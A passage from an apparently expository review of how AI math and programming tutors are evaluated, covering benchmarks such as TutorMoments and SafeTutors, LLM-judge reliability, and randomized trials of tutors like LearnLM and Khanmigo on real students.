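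A tutor's win rate depends as much on its instructions as on the model. Detailed instructions raised GPT-4o's win rate from 0.50 to 0.82 but left the smallest Llama's unchanged. A published win rate therefore applies to a model with a particular prompt, and a developer who uses a different prompt may get a very different tutor.

In October 2026, Macina and colleagues published newer scores alongside EDUARDO. EDUARDO-27B averaged 0.79 and Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 0.80 across the three tasks on student understanding and the four measures of replies. They also used Ped-RM to score 500 replies from the middle of MathDial conversations and had Gemini 3.1 Pro rate the same replies from 1 to 5. The last column comes from full conversations with EDUARDO's simulated student.

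| Tutor | Ped-RM score | Win rate over teachers | Gemini's rating of the teaching | Conversations with leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EDUARDO-27B | 9.04 | 89% | 3.74 | 9% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 8.34 | 82% | 3.67 | 9% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 7.67 | 78% | 3.78 | 7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7.63 | 75% | 3.85 | 5% |
| Qwen3-14B | 7.01 | 70% | 3.05 | 98% |

Ped-RM and Gemini both rank Qwen3-14B last of the five models but nearly reverse the order of the other four. Gemini ranks itself first and the other Gemini model second, which could reflect bias toward its own model family. Ped-RM could equally be overrating the frequent guiding questions that EDUARDO learned to produce. Without human ratings of the same replies, there's no way to tell which ranking is closer to a teacher's.

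A single reply can reveal little about how a model teaches over a whole conversation. Ped-RM preferred Qwen3-14B's replies to the teachers' 70% of the time, yet Qwen3-14B gave away the solution in nearly all of its own conversations. Those conversations used different problems, but that can hardly explain a gap this large. When a teacher has already set the style of a conversation, the model only has to write one more reply that matches it.

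### Passing a checklist at the wrong moment

Scale AI's *TutorBench*, released in 2025, also scores replies against written criteria, covering tasks such as explaining a topic to a particular student and supporting active learning. Of the 16 models tested, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were effectively tied for the highest score, at 55.65% and 55.33%. The leading models all passed fewer than 60% of the criteria for guiding, diagnosing and supporting students.

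Scale AI kept a conversation only if at least three of five leading models scored below 50% on it. The benchmark therefore shows where models struggle on hard cases, but its low scores don't measure how often they fail in ordinary tutoring. Scale AI selected hard conversations to leave room for later models to improve.

A more basic weakness of checklists is that the right amount of help depends on the student. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) argues that most tutoring benchmarks reward the same behaviour in every situation, such as never giving the answer or always offering a hint. Its researchers helped build TutorMoments, which takes the situation into account.

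Suppose the algebra student has now solved 5(x − 2) = 20 and two similar equations without help. The next problem is 4(x + 1) = 24. Before the student has written anything, the tutor asks, "What does the 4 multiply?"

This reply does well on the three MRBench criteria described above because it offers guidance, the student can act on it, and it doesn't give away the answer. Ped-RM would probably score it highly too, since it learned to give higher scores to questions and hints.

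TutorMoments would probably give it no credit. A student who keeps getting such problems right is ready for something harder, or at least for a chance to work alone, and this tutor helped before seeing whether the student needed help. Zhang and colleagues print a real session in which a student said they could do the next problem without help, and the tutor led them through it with guiding questions anyway. The teacher who reviewed the session called this over-scaffolding, meaning help that makes the task easier than it needs to be.

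"Try this one on your own" would probably be graded as a suitable challenge under TutorMoments but as lacking guidance on a checklist.

### Replaying real tutoring moments

Zhang and colleagues built TutorMoments from remote mathematics sessions with American students in grades 2 to 7. The sessions averaged 54 minutes and 384 turns. Twenty-seven experienced teachers looked for moments when the tutor made, or should have made, an important choice. For each moment, they described the situation, what the tutor did and how well it worked. They found 1,536 moments in 122 sessions, and an average of 3.5 teachers described each one.

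The researchers then used majority votes to sort the moments by whether the student needed scaffolding or was ready for a push for *rigor*. A push for rigor makes the task more demanding, for example by asking for a justification or stepping back. Experienced teachers often disagreed about this. When several commented on whether a moment suited scaffolding, they all agreed 68% of the time, compared with 63% for rigor. Even a very good tutor would therefore lose some points for choices that many teachers would defend.

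The test uses 260 moments of each type. The tutor model reads the real session up to the moment of choice, then takes over for three turns, with two student turns in between. Claude Opus 4.6 plays the student, using a description of the real student's behaviour and the rest of the original session. Even with this information, the simulated student learned unnaturally well in pilot runs, so the benchmark scores only what the tutor does.

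Claude Opus 4.8 does the scoring. It first describes the tutor's actions in the format that the teachers used, then breaks the description into short statements, which it uses to decide whether the tutor scaffolded, pushed for rigor or over-scaffolded. The score for rigor is

$$R = \frac{1}{|M_R|}\sum_{m \in M_R} r_m$$

where $M_R$ is the set of moments that called for rigor, and $r_m$ is 1 if the tutor pushed for rigor without over-scaffolding and 0 otherwise. The scaffolding score works the same way at the other moments. A third score gives the share of all moments in which the tutor avoided over-scaffolding.

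| Tutor | Scaffolding, plain prompt | Rigor, plain prompt | Avoids over-scaffolding, plain prompt | Scaffolding, detailed prompt | Rigor, detailed prompt | Avoids over-scaffolding, detailed prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 61.5% | 20.8% | 46.2% | 85.8% | 83.1% | 89.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72.7% | 22.3% | 54.6% | 89.6% | 71.2% | 85.4% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 72.3% | 15.8% | 59.8% | 88.5% | 64.6% | 81.7% |
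| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 48.5% | 8.8% | 37.9% | 71.2% | 49.2% | 62.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 26.9% | 4.6% | 17.3% | 77.3% | 53.1% | 66.5% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 18.1% | 2.3% | 18.8% | 73.8% | 40.4% | 59.8% |

The plain prompt tells the model to use everything it knows about great tutoring. The detailed prompt explains when to scaffold and when to push for rigor, and the benchmark scores those same choices.

With the plain prompt, every model helped too much and rarely challenged a student who was ready. GPT-5.5 earned credit for rigor at only 12 of the 260 moments. The detailed prompt made a larger difference than the choice of model. With it, even GPT-5.4 mini matched or beat every model with the plain prompt on all three scores. But the detailed prompt describes the scoring rules, so this result probably exaggerates how much ordinary instructions would help.

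### How far to trust the scorer

Zhang and colleagues checked their scorer by running it on what the human tutors did and comparing the results with the teachers' descriptions.

| Claude Opus 4.8's judgement | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tutor scaffolded | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| The tutor pushed for rigor | 0.76 | 0.55 | 0.64 |
| The tutor over-scaffolded, according to at least one teacher | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.70 |
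| The tutor over-scaffolded, according to at least two teachers | 0.36 | 0.82 | 0.50 |

The scorer recognises scaffolding reliably but misses 45% of the pushes for rigor that teachers described. If the scorer makes the same errors with language-model tutors, they push for rigor about 36% more often than it counts (0.76/0.55), though the true rates with the plain prompt would still be low.

Over-scaffolding is a bigger problem, because it cancels credit on the other scores. At least two teachers had mentioned over-scaffolding in only 36% of the cases where Claude Opus 4.8 reported it. Some of the remaining cases may be real faults that the other teachers didn't think worth writing down, but a tutor could still lose credit for help that most teachers would have accepted.

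Claude Opus 4.8 also scores itself. It doesn't rank first with the plain prompt, so there's no obvious sign of favouritism, but its lead on rigor with the detailed prompt should be checked with another scorer.

Macina and colleagues tested EDUARDO on these moments in October 2026, using Gemini models as both student and judge. In their test, Claude Opus 4.8 with a plain prompt scored 0.48 for rigor and 0.83 for scaffolding, compared with 0.21 and 0.62 in the original test. Scores from the two papers are therefore not comparable.

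In the October test, with a plain prompt, EDUARDO-27B scored highest on scaffolding (0.96) and on avoiding too much help (0.76), while Claude led on rigor with 0.48 to EDUARDO's 0.44. When the prompt described the scoring, Claude's rigor score rose to 0.92 and EDUARDO's to 0.67.

Neither set of scores shows directly whether a tutor *adapts*. A tutor that asked for a justification at every moment could do well on rigor without ever reading the situation, and the scaffolding score wouldn't penalise the extra challenge. Zhang and colleagues therefore sort every action into 13 types of move. Six of these are scaffolding, four are rigor, two are neutral, and the last is a category for everything else. They then compare how often each move occurs in the two kinds of moment:

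$$D_{\text{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_{k=1}^{13} P(k) \log \frac{P(k)}{Q(k)}$$

Here $P(k)$ is the share of move $k$ at moments that call for rigor, and $Q(k)$ is its share at moments that call for scaffolding. The result is zero if the tutor uses the same mix of moves at both kinds of moments.

The detailed prompt raised this measure from 0.13 to 0.35 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 but left Claude Opus 4.8 at 0.18, even though Opus's rigor score had quadrupled. Sonnet scored slightly lower than Opus on rigor (79%) but adapted much more to the two kinds of moment, which is arguably closer to what the benchmark is supposed to test.

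### Human tutors as the standard

The meaning of a win rate over human teachers depends on who the teachers are. The tutors in TutorMoments were trained volunteers and college students on a work-study programme. Scored in the same way as the models, they reached 45.8% for scaffolding, 18.2% for rigor and 49.6% for avoiding over-scaffolding. These scores are within the range of models given the plain prompt and far below those of most models given the detailed one.

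Macina and colleagues report that in roughly 29% of their moves, the human tutors told the student answers or worked through the problem with them. They found that leading models without special instructions use a fairly similar mix of moves, and they concluded that a good tutor model has to depart from that mix.

That conclusion is reasonable for these tutors, but the 29% doesn't measure bad tutoring. Where the teachers' votes were clear, about three quarters of the moments called for scaffolding, and explaining an idea to a stuck student can be the right choice. Experienced teachers who know their students well might explain less, or explain just as much but at better times.

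MathTutorBench has a similar problem. It compares a model's replies with those of MathDial teachers, who were typing to a simulated student, and novice tutors from Bridge. A model that beats these replies 75% of the time may be excellent, or it may only be better than a hurried "Try again". Bridge's expert rewrites are a stronger comparison because the experts had time to consider what the reply should have been.

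Comparing a model with *good* teaching requires people who can recognise it, and even their judgements vary. TutorMoments may make the best use of human tutors, by taking realistic situations from their sessions and having other teachers decide what each situation called for.

### Whether help is ever withdrawn

A single reply can't show whether a tutor gradually withdraws support. A hint that is good teaching on the first problem may, on the tenth, mean that the student has learned to wait for it. MathTutorBench scores only one reply, so it can't distinguish these cases. TutorMoments supplies the earlier conversation, which often shows that the student is ready to work alone, but it follows the tutor for only three turns.

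These scores can miss the loss of a teaching move. Training removed independent work entirely from EDUARDO-27B's moves, yet the model has the highest Ped-RM score on MathDial and the highest plain-prompt scaffolding score in the October test. Its rigor score even rose, from 0.31 to 0.44, because asking the student to justify an answer and stepping back both count as rigor. The loss is visible only in the list of individual moves. A test that spans several related problems could measure fading directly.

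Longer conversations also test whether a tutor gives in. In *SAFETUTORS*, Hazra, Ghuku and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models on mathematics, physics and chemistry. They treat over-helping as a safety problem, along with false explanations and encouraging dependence on the tutor. For example, they count a tutor as unsafe if it replies with the full solution when a student working on 3x + 5 = 20 asks, "Is x = 2?"

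The benchmark has 3,135 single questions and 2,820 conversations of five to eight turns, covering 11 categories of harm. A language model wrote the student's messages to provoke a particular kind of harm. In the conversations, the pressure increases from turn to turn. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model vote on whether the tutor's output was harmful.

The most widely quoted result is that "pedagogical" harm rises from 17.7% with single questions to 77.8% in conversations. This category, one of 11, covers students trusting the tutor too much, depending on it or becoming attached to it. The average over all categories rises by only 6 to 11 percentage points, depending on the subject, and false or misleading content falls from about 61% to 12%. The single-question and conversation sets also use different questions, so the figures don't show what would happen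 if the same conversation went on longer.

GPT-5-mini changed the most. In physics, its average over the 11 categories was 34% with single questions, by far the lowest of any model, and 74% in conversations. A developer who tested only single questions would have thought it much safer than it is with a persistent student. (The paper's claim that every model exceeds 60% in at least five categories with single questions is wrong for GPT-5-mini, which does so in two categories in physics and three in chemistry.)

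The 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 was not reliably safer than the 7-billion-parameter version. With single questions, it did less harm in 17 of the 33 combinations of subject and category, and more in 14.

Hazra and colleagues had two doctoral students with teaching experience label 900 single replies and 300 conversations. They report a Cohen's κ of 0.76, which is good agreement (1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce). They don't say whether this is agreement between the two students or between the students and the automatic judges, and only agreement with the judges would validate the harm rates. GPT-5.2 also filtered the questions before voting on the replies, so its judgments of harm affected both the test and the scores.

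*PEBBLE*, an initial 2025 benchmark for long conversations, uses an LLM judge to score every turn on five qualities, such as diagnosing misconceptions and providing emotional support. The formula also subtracts points for overhelping, but this fixed penalty for each turn can't reward a tutor for giving less help as the student improves.

### Letting educators choose

People can judge whole conversations without relying on a model's idea of good teaching. For *Evaluating Gemini in an Arena for Learning* (2025), Google's LearnLM team had 189 educators play students in blind conversations with two models, producing 1,333 pairs of conversations. Other experts read each pair and chose the better tutor. The earlier LearnLM test also worked this way.

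Leaving out ties, the readers preferred Gemini 2.5 Pro to GPT-4o 81.8% of the time, to OpenAI's o3 74.2%, to Claude 3.7 Sonnet 71.3%, and to ChatGPT-4o, a separate version of GPT-4o, 61.0%. The researchers ranked the models with Elo ratings, which they fitted to all the choices at once. On the usual scale, the chance that model $i$ beats model $j$ is

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_j - R_i)/400}}$$

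where $R_i$ and $R_j$ are the ratings. Taken alone, a 61.0% win rate corresponds to a lead of 78 points and an 81.8% win rate to 261.

The educators who had played the students disagreed. They rated Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT-4o equally when asked which had better helped them reach their goal. One wrote of ChatGPT-4o, "As a lazy student, I'd have loved it," but thought it was a poor tutor. Google had found a similar split in the LearnLM test.

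The arena results also support the finding that technical skill and teaching ability don't improve together. On a separate test of spotting mistakes in mathematics, o3 was right 83.0% of the time and ChatGPT-4o 79.6%. But the readers ranked ChatGPT-4o second as a tutor, while o3 tied with Claude for third.

The main weakness is that Google wrote the rubric, chose the scenarios and ran the comparison, after training Gemini on its own principles of good teaching. The blind design prevents raters from favouring a brand, but the scenarios could still suit Gemini. The method is worth copying, but the ranking is no use for choosing a model today because all of these models are more than a year old.

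### Which benchmark for which decision

A developer who needs to compare versions of a model during training should use MathTutorBench, because it takes few resources to run and is repeatable. They should read the win rate together with the scores for finding mistakes, since a tutor can ask pleasant questions without knowing what the student got wrong. If Ped-RM also supplied the training reward, the developer needs a different scorer.

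TutorMoments is the better choice for selecting a model or writing the instructions for a mathematics tutor. It includes recent models, shows how much a prompt changes their tutoring, and tests whether the help suits the student. The developer should run every candidate with the same simulated student and the same judge. Teachers should also read a sample of the replays, particularly those the scorer marks as over-scaffolding.

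The multi-turn part of SafeTutors is a useful stress test to run before releasing a tutor to students who will press it for answers. Its harm rates come from deliberately difficult conversations, so they are better for comparing two versions of a tutor than for predicting classroom behavior. TutorBench's individual criteria can help find weaknesses in explanations and feedback, though its published ranking is out of date.

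A school system choosing between products has the strongest reason to pay for human judges. It could run a small arena with its own teachers and lesson material. It could also have students use the tutors, because results from the existing arena suggest that students and people reading the transcripts may prefer different ones. Even then, the school system would learn only which tutor people prefer. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet tested whether tutors that score well on TutorMoments improve real students' learning, and the same question remains open for Ped-RM's win rates.

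## Testing trained tutors on real learners

To find out whether a tutor helps students solve more problems on their own, researchers have to test real students after it teaches them. Adak and colleagues coded 88 studies dated through the end of August 2026. Most evaluated the teaching in some form, but only 10 measured human learning, and only one measured transfer or delayed retention.

### Five levels of evidence

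Adak and colleagues sort the studies by the strongest claim about learners that each one supports.

| Level | What the study measures | Studies with this as their highest level |
|---|---|---|
| E1 | Whether a component works or a response is sound | 12 |
| E2 | Quality of the teaching, according to people or a model | 49 |
| E3 | What happens next in the task or conversation | 17 |
| E4 | Learning gains in real students | 9 |
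| E5 | Transfer or delayed retention in real students | 1 |

Suppose a tutor asks the algebra student to put 14/3 back into the equation. If experienced teachers approve of the question, that is E2. If the student, who may be simulated, then corrects the mistake, that is E3. E4 requires real students to do better on a test because of the tutoring, and E5 requires them to do so weeks later or on material they haven't practised.

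The levels rank claims, not the quality of the research. A careful study of teaching quality can be better work than a sloppy trial, and many of the 88 studies were not designed to measure learning. Assigning studies to levels also involves some judgement. For example, Adak and colleagues credit 34 studies with measuring a later outcome but place seven of those at E2.

Only one of the 15 studies that optimised a tutor reaches E4, and it used reinforcement learning to choose the practice problems rather than the tutor's words. None of the 14 studies that used simulated students reaches E4.

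The list is incomplete. It leaves out an experiment with ChatGPT-like tutors in a Turkish high school and a trial of LearnLM in British classrooms, both of which tested students. More than 10 studies therefore belong at the top two levels, though neither of the omitted studies involves a tutor trained against simulated students.

### What a sound trial needs

Researchers should assign students to the tutor at random, because students who choose to use one may already be more motivated or further behind. They should also state exactly what the other students receive. A tutor can beat a page of hints and still be worse than a human, and beating either one doesn't show that its training helped. To test a reward based on simulated students, researchers should compare the tutor with the same language model, given the same instructions but not trained with that reward.

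Students should take the post-test without the tutor, because otherwise the score partly measures what the tutor can do. A second test some weeks later shows how much they remember, and a log of their messages shows whether they used the tutor. The main analysis should compare everyone assigned to each group, including those who ignored the tutor, because comparing only the heavy users would bring back the systematic differences between groups that random assignment is meant to prevent.

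The trial also has to be large enough. With $n$ students in each of two equal groups, the standard error of the difference between their average scores is roughly

$$\text{SE} \approx \sqrt{\frac{2}{n}}$$

in standard deviations (SD) of the test score. For an 80% chance of detecting a real effect at the usual 5% significance level, the effect has to be about 2.8 standard errors. With 36 students per group, that is 0.66 SD, which would be a huge effect for a school programme. Detecting an effect of 0.15 SD takes about 700 students per group, or somewhat fewer if the analysis adjusts for earlier scores.

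Most trials have been fairly small. *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Chung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) looked at the 44 studies of learning performance in a meta-analysis of ChatGPT in education. The median group had about 35 to 37 students, and 31 of the studies lasted eight weeks or less. Small trials that report a significant benefit tend to exaggerate it, because only a large estimate can reach significance in a small sample.

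Assigning whole classes instead of individual students requires an even larger sample, because classmates share a teacher and tend to have similar scores. If each class has $m$ students and the correlation between classmates' scores is $\rho$, the required number of students grows by a factor of $1 + (m-1)\rho$. With 25 students per class and a correlation of 0.15, the trial needs 4.6 times as many students.

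### Better practice, worse exam

The Turkish experiment shows why students have to take the post-test without AI help. *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani et al., 2025) reports that nearly a thousand high-school students practised mathematics and then took an exam without AI. Some practised with a plain chat interface to GPT-4, others with a guarded version of the same model instructed to give hints instead of answers, and a control group with neither.

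Students who used the plain chatbot scored 48% higher on the practice problems than the control group, and those who used the guarded tutor scored 127% higher. On the exam, the plain chatbot group scored 17% lower than the control group. The guarded tutor group largely avoided this harm but showed no clear gain.

Both versions were prompted, and neither was trained to teach. The experiment is therefore good evidence that restricting answers matters, but it doesn't test whether reinforcement learning restricts them better than a careful prompt does. It also gives a reason to distrust rewards like TutorRL's, which test the simulated student with the conversation still in view, because even the plain chatbot would have scored well on that kind of test.

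The best-known positive result also comes from a prompted tutor. In *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning*, Kestin, Miller and colleagues (2025) studied 194 students in a Harvard physics course. Each student took one lesson with an AI tutor and another in an active-learning class with an experienced instructor, in random order. The website Live in the Future reports that the AI tutor had an advantage of 0.73 to 1.3 SD and that students spent 49 minutes on the lesson instead of 60.

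These effects are very large, and the comparison was with good teaching. But the students took the test right after the lesson, on the material it covered, so the result doesn't show what they remembered a month later. The AI lesson also let students work at their own pace through carefully prepared material, so some of the advantage could have come from the pacing or the material rather than the conversation. The audit lists the tutor as having no tutoring-specific training.

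Adak and colleagues cite a trial of Ruffle&Riley, a conversational tutor that follows an editable script. Students who used it were more engaged than those who simply read the text, but they showed no significant short-term advantage in learning.

### A fine-tuned tutor with a human in charge

In a seven-week trial described in *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), Google's LearnLM team and the learning platform Eedi tested LearnLM with 165 students aged 13 to 15 in five British secondary schools. Google had fine-tuned the model to follow teaching instructions.

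Whenever students got the first question in a unit wrong, the platform gave them either a pre-written hint about their particular mistake (91 students) or a chat with a tutor (74 students). For each chat, it chose at random between a human tutor alone and LearnLM supervised by a human tutor, who could approve, edit or replace each of LearnLM's messages before the student saw it. LearnLM received the question, the student's wrong answer, an explanation of the likely misconception and instructions to teach Socratically.

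| Outcome after the help | Written hint | Human tutor | Supervised LearnLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same question right on the next attempt | 65.4% | 91.2% | 93.0% |
| Any later question in the unit right | 86.8% | 94.9% | 95.4% |
| First question of the next unit right | 56.2% | 60.7% | 66.2% |

The first two rows mostly show that a live conversation helps students correct a mistake. They are weaker evidence of learning, because a student who has just talked through a four-option question may remember which option to pick.

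The last row is the most informative. It shows how students did, without help, on the first question of the next unit, which covered a new topic that built on the previous one. Those who had talked to LearnLM did 5.5 percentage points better than those who had talked to a human, with a 95% credible interval from 1.4 points worse to 12.4 points better. The researchers estimated a 93.6% probability that supervised LearnLM was better, which is encouraging, but it may have made no difference or been slightly worse.

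The reported probability that supervised LearnLM beat the written hints at this kind of transfer is above 99.9%, which looks too high. The interval for the hints is only four percentage points wide, about what 2,400 independent answers would give, but the answers came from 91 students. Answers from the same student tend to be similar, so the real uncertainty is probably larger. This affects the comparison between LearnLM and the human tutors less, because the same students could get both.

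The trial also can't measure the cumulative effect of either LearnLM or human tutoring, because students switched between the two and took what they learned from one into sessions with the other. Some tutors said they had picked up new questions from supervising LearnLM, and they may have used those questions in their own sessions.

Tutors approved 74.4% of LearnLM's 3,617 drafts unchanged, and a later review found five factual errors and no harmful content. The most common reason for changing a message was pacing (44.3% of edits). LearnLM would keep asking students to explain answers they had already got right, and one tutor said they typically responded, "No, I've got it. I know what I'm doing."

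This is a problem for the training methods covered earlier. EDUARDO's reward led it to ask for far more justifications, and its simulated student never lost patience. The results in the British classrooms might have been worse if an adult hadn't removed many of the questions that would have annoyed students.

The trial supports a combination of fine-tuning, a detailed prompt, a known misconception and a supervising teacher. It didn't include the original Gemini model with the same prompt and supervisor, so the fine-tuning's contribution is unknown.

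### Reinforcement learning that picks the next problem

The trained tutor that reaches E4 in the audit comes from Chung and colleagues, who ran a five-month Python course in ten Taipei high schools. Every student had the same lessons and the same chatbot, which was prompted to withhold answers until the student had made a serious effort. The order of the practice problems differed between two groups. One group got a fixed sequence from easy to hard within each module, while an algorithm chose the difficulty of each problem for the other group.

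The algorithm uses three numbers to describe a student in a given module: how well they perform at the start, how well they could perform after solving everything, and how fast they improve. It keeps many guesses about these numbers and updates them after each problem. A language model estimates how many serious attempts the student made and how productive the chat was, because right and wrong answers alone would be of little use. Beginners' code nearly always fails at first, often because of a typo.

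Before choosing a problem, the algorithm simulates many possible sequences of difficulty levels. It picks the sequence that should leave the student performing best, assigns the first problem, and then plans again. The simulated student consists of three numbers, with learning rules fitted to data from an earlier pilot. The simulation doesn't include hints, so the algorithm's success can't validate a simulator that has to respond to them.

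Students took the final exam in person, on paper and without devices. The group with personalised sequences scored 0.15 SD higher (95% confidence interval roughly 0.02 to 0.28). The effect is smaller than Harvard's but in some ways more convincing, because it comes from a whole course and students had good reason to take the exam seriously, since passing earned them a government-endorsed certificate they could use in college applications.

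Chung and colleagues say that 0.15 SD could equal six to nine months of schooling. The conversion is based on a normal gain of 0.20 to 0.30 SD per school year, taken from international comparisons of general skills. It's hard to see how that applies to an introductory Python exam, so 0.15 SD is the better number to remember.

The analysis covers 770 of the 1,047 students who took part. The researchers excluded those who dropped out, those flagged for cheating and some whose programme wasn't comparable. Attrition probably didn't create the effect, since it did not differ significantly between the groups, but a trial that tested everyone would be stronger. The Hechinger Report notes that the students had all volunteered, and volunteers may practise more diligently than a typical class.

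Beginners gained 0.22 SD, while students with some experience gained almost nothing. Students with personalised sequences completed about as many problems as the comparison group, but spent more time and made more attempts on them. In a statistical analysis, this extra effort accounted for nearly all of the benefit. That is plausible, but the researchers didn't assign effort at random, so some unmeasured difference could have raised both effort and exam scores.

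### Students who hardly use the tutor

In the Taipei trial, keeping students working may have mattered more than anything the chatbot wrote. Two American studies suggest what happens when a tutor doesn't keep them working.

*One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) reports a two-year trial in 18 Tennessee middle schools. Students assigned to the programme used Khan Academy's exercises with its AI tutor, Khanmigo, during their existing remedial mathematics sessions. Khanmigo runs on OpenAI's technology, and Khan Academy configured it to coach rather than give answers. The audit lists no tutoring-specific training for it.

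Assignment to the programme raised mathematics scores by 1.3 national percentile ranks per term, or about 0.06 to 0.08 SD a year. Oreopoulos and Low point out that these gains are similar to those from Khan Academy practice without AI, so the exercises may account for most of the improvement.

The usage records make this more likely. Although 96% of students tried Khanmigo at least once, the median student messaged it on only a third of practice days. Students messaged it in just 17% of sessions where they made a mistake. Most of their messages were bare answers or clicks on suggested prompts. Chalkbeat reports that many students also went off topic or tried to persuade Khanmigo to give them the answer.

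In *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*, Sal Khan, who founded and runs Khan Academy, instead emphasises a gain of 0.14 SD. This figure comes from a secondary analysis of students below grade level and is adjusted to reflect a full year of active participation. It may be a fair guess at what the programme could do for students who stick with it, but a school deciding whether to adopt the programme should expect a gain closer to 0.06 to 0.08 SD unless it has a way to get students to participate.

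Students used a reading programme even less. According to Chalkbeat's *Research on AI tutoring ran into a problem* (2026), researchers randomly assigned students to work with an AI tutor either alone or with a person who provided encouragement and technical help. The students were supposed to complete two 30-minute sessions a week. According to LA School Report, they averaged about two minutes a week in one district and five in another, which is too little for the quality of the tutor's replies to matter much.

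Low use also makes a failed trial difficult to interpret. If one student in five uses a tutor meaningfully and it raises their scores by 0.30 SD, the average effect across everyone assigned to it is 0.06 SD. A useless tutor with excellent exercises could produce the same average. Usage logs help distinguish these two cases, but adding a third group that gets the exercises without the AI would do so more reliably.

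None of the simulated students described earlier can prepare a tutor for students who leave, because the training program makes them answer every message. Developers could train a simulator to stop replying or close the window, which would give the tutor some incentive to keep students interested. The simulator would need realistic data on when students leave, and the reward would have to count the learning they miss by leaving. Otherwise, the tutor might learn to keep students chatting whether or not they learn.

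### The one delayed test in the audit

The study that Adak and colleagues place at E5, *Making AI Tutoring Productive* (Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues, 2026), tested *mastery practice* in mathematics. In mastery practice, students continue with an exercise until they get three problems right in a row. More students reached three in a row under this rule, but the rule did not by itself improve their scores on a later test.

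Results were better when the mastery practice included an AI tutor, but the delayed gains were only marginally significant and came mainly from material in the first exercise that the students had practised. This is fairly weak evidence of retention and offers little support for transfer to unfamiliar problems, which is the harder half of what E5 covers. The audit records no tutoring-specific training here either.

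The mastery rule alone failed, since students could give three correct answers in a row without remembering more later. Most rewards in this field are less strict than that rule, so training a tutor on immediate success may not improve retention either.

### No trial of a tutor trained on simulated students

As of August 2026, no published trial appears to have measured what people learn from a language model trained with simulated students. TutorRL, PEARL and EDUARDO were tested with simulated students, and the evaluation of StudentSim's chess tutor stopped at expert ratings. The audit may have missed a recent or obscure trial, but none of the well-known methods has one.

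The closest attempt, *Learning to Prompt* (Chang, Hogan and colleagues, 2026), trained a router instead of the tutor model. The router is a small network that picks one of 20 prompts for the tutor based on the lesson's subject and topic. One prompt has the tutor act as a supportive coach. Another, named after the physicist Richard Feynman, has the student teach the material to the tutor.

The router was first trained on simulated students with three levels of motivation. After each conversation, GPT-5 mini checked 14 features, such as scaffolding and signs of understanding, and their weighted sum became the reward. In simulation, the fully trained router averaged 0.694, compared with 0.647 for the prompt that the Dutch tutoring company Futurewhiz already used and 0.640 for a version of TutorRL's prompt.

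In March and April 2026, the researchers tested a different router, with a shorter period of simulated practice, on real high-school students and continued to update it with their conversations. Across 656 conversations with 359 students, the router scored 0.565 and the company's prompt scored 0.569, so the advantage seen in simulation had disappeared. The shorter training may explain part of the difference between the simulated and real results, but not necessarily all of it.

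Students also went on to a practice exercise about equally often, 19.1% of the time when the router used its preferred prompt and 19.6% with the company's prompt. When the router sampled among prompts, the rate was 28.1%, though this difference wasn't statistically significant. Conversations of at least five turns were about three turns shorter with the router, which could mean more efficient teaching or students giving up sooner. There was no post-test, and too few students did the exercises to measure learning.

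The most useful result is that the router, which had learned from simulated students to favour the Feynman prompt, switched to the coach after feedback from real students. The coach scored better with them. The Feynman prompt asks students to explain the topic to the tutor. A simulated student can always produce an explanation, but a teenager who came for help because they didn't understand the topic may not be able to.

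## Whether the trained behaviour is a disposition or a style

Researchers can study what training has changed in a tutor model before running a trial on people. They can vary the model's instructions, setting or student and see how much of its teaching behaviour remains. These tests help show whether the model has a lasting disposition to teach or only the style of a teacher.

### Telling the two apart

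A tutor with a disposition to teach does what will help the learner work alone later, across many settings, so its behaviour depends on the learner's state. A tutor with only a style uses the forms of teaching, such as short messages and guiding questions, whether or not they help. Ai2 similarly describes good tutoring as a judgement about what a student needs at that moment rather than a single fixed behaviour.

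A tutor that always asks questions helps some students more than others. Asking a student to put 14/3 back into the original equation is useful if they multiplied only the x by 3. A similar question wastes the time of a student who has just solved four equations alone, and it does little for one who doesn't know what a bracket means. Someone who read only the first conversation couldn't tell whether the tutor had a disposition or a style.

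Let $p(m \mid \ell, c)$ be the probability that the tutor makes move $m$ when the learner is in state $\ell$ and the setting is $c$. The setting includes the instructions, the subject and the interface. If the tutor has a disposition to teach, this probability changes with $\ell$ in ways that help the learner, and changes little with parts of $c$ that make no difference to the learner. If the tutor has only a style, the probability hardly changes with $\ell$. Most tutors, including human ones, are probably in between.

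Behaviour in one setting can mislead because, as philosophers have long noticed, other factors can mask a disposition that is present or mimic one that is absent. A fragile glass packed in foam survives a fall, but it is still fragile. A steel cup with a small explosive hidden in it would shatter on impact, but it isn't fragile. Likewise, an instruction to reply in one line could mask a model's disposition to teach, and a prompt that lists everything a good teacher does could mimic that disposition in a model that would otherwise just give the answer.

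Dispositions also show only under certain conditions. Glass breaks when something hits it, and a good teacher doesn't quiz a friend who asks for the time. So a model that teaches only when its instructions call for it, which is the aim of LearnLM's training, may still have a disposition to teach. To have one, it would have to respond to each student's needs once it started teaching, including in situations the instructions don't cover.

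### Changing the prompt

Macina and colleagues ran EDUARDO-27B and the model they trained it from, Qwen3.8-27B, on 100 TutorMoments situations. They tested each model once with a plain prompt and once with a prompt that included the benchmark's rubric.

| Score and prompt | Qwen3.8-27B, before training | EDUARDO-27B |
|---|---|---|
| Scaffolding, plain prompt | 0.60 | 0.96 |
| Scaffolding, with the rubric | 0.90 | 0.98 |
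| Rigor, plain prompt | 0.31 | 0.44 |
| Rigor, with the rubric | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| Avoids over-scaffolding, plain prompt | 0.52 | 0.76 |
| Avoids over-scaffolding, with the rubric | 0.81 | 0.86 |

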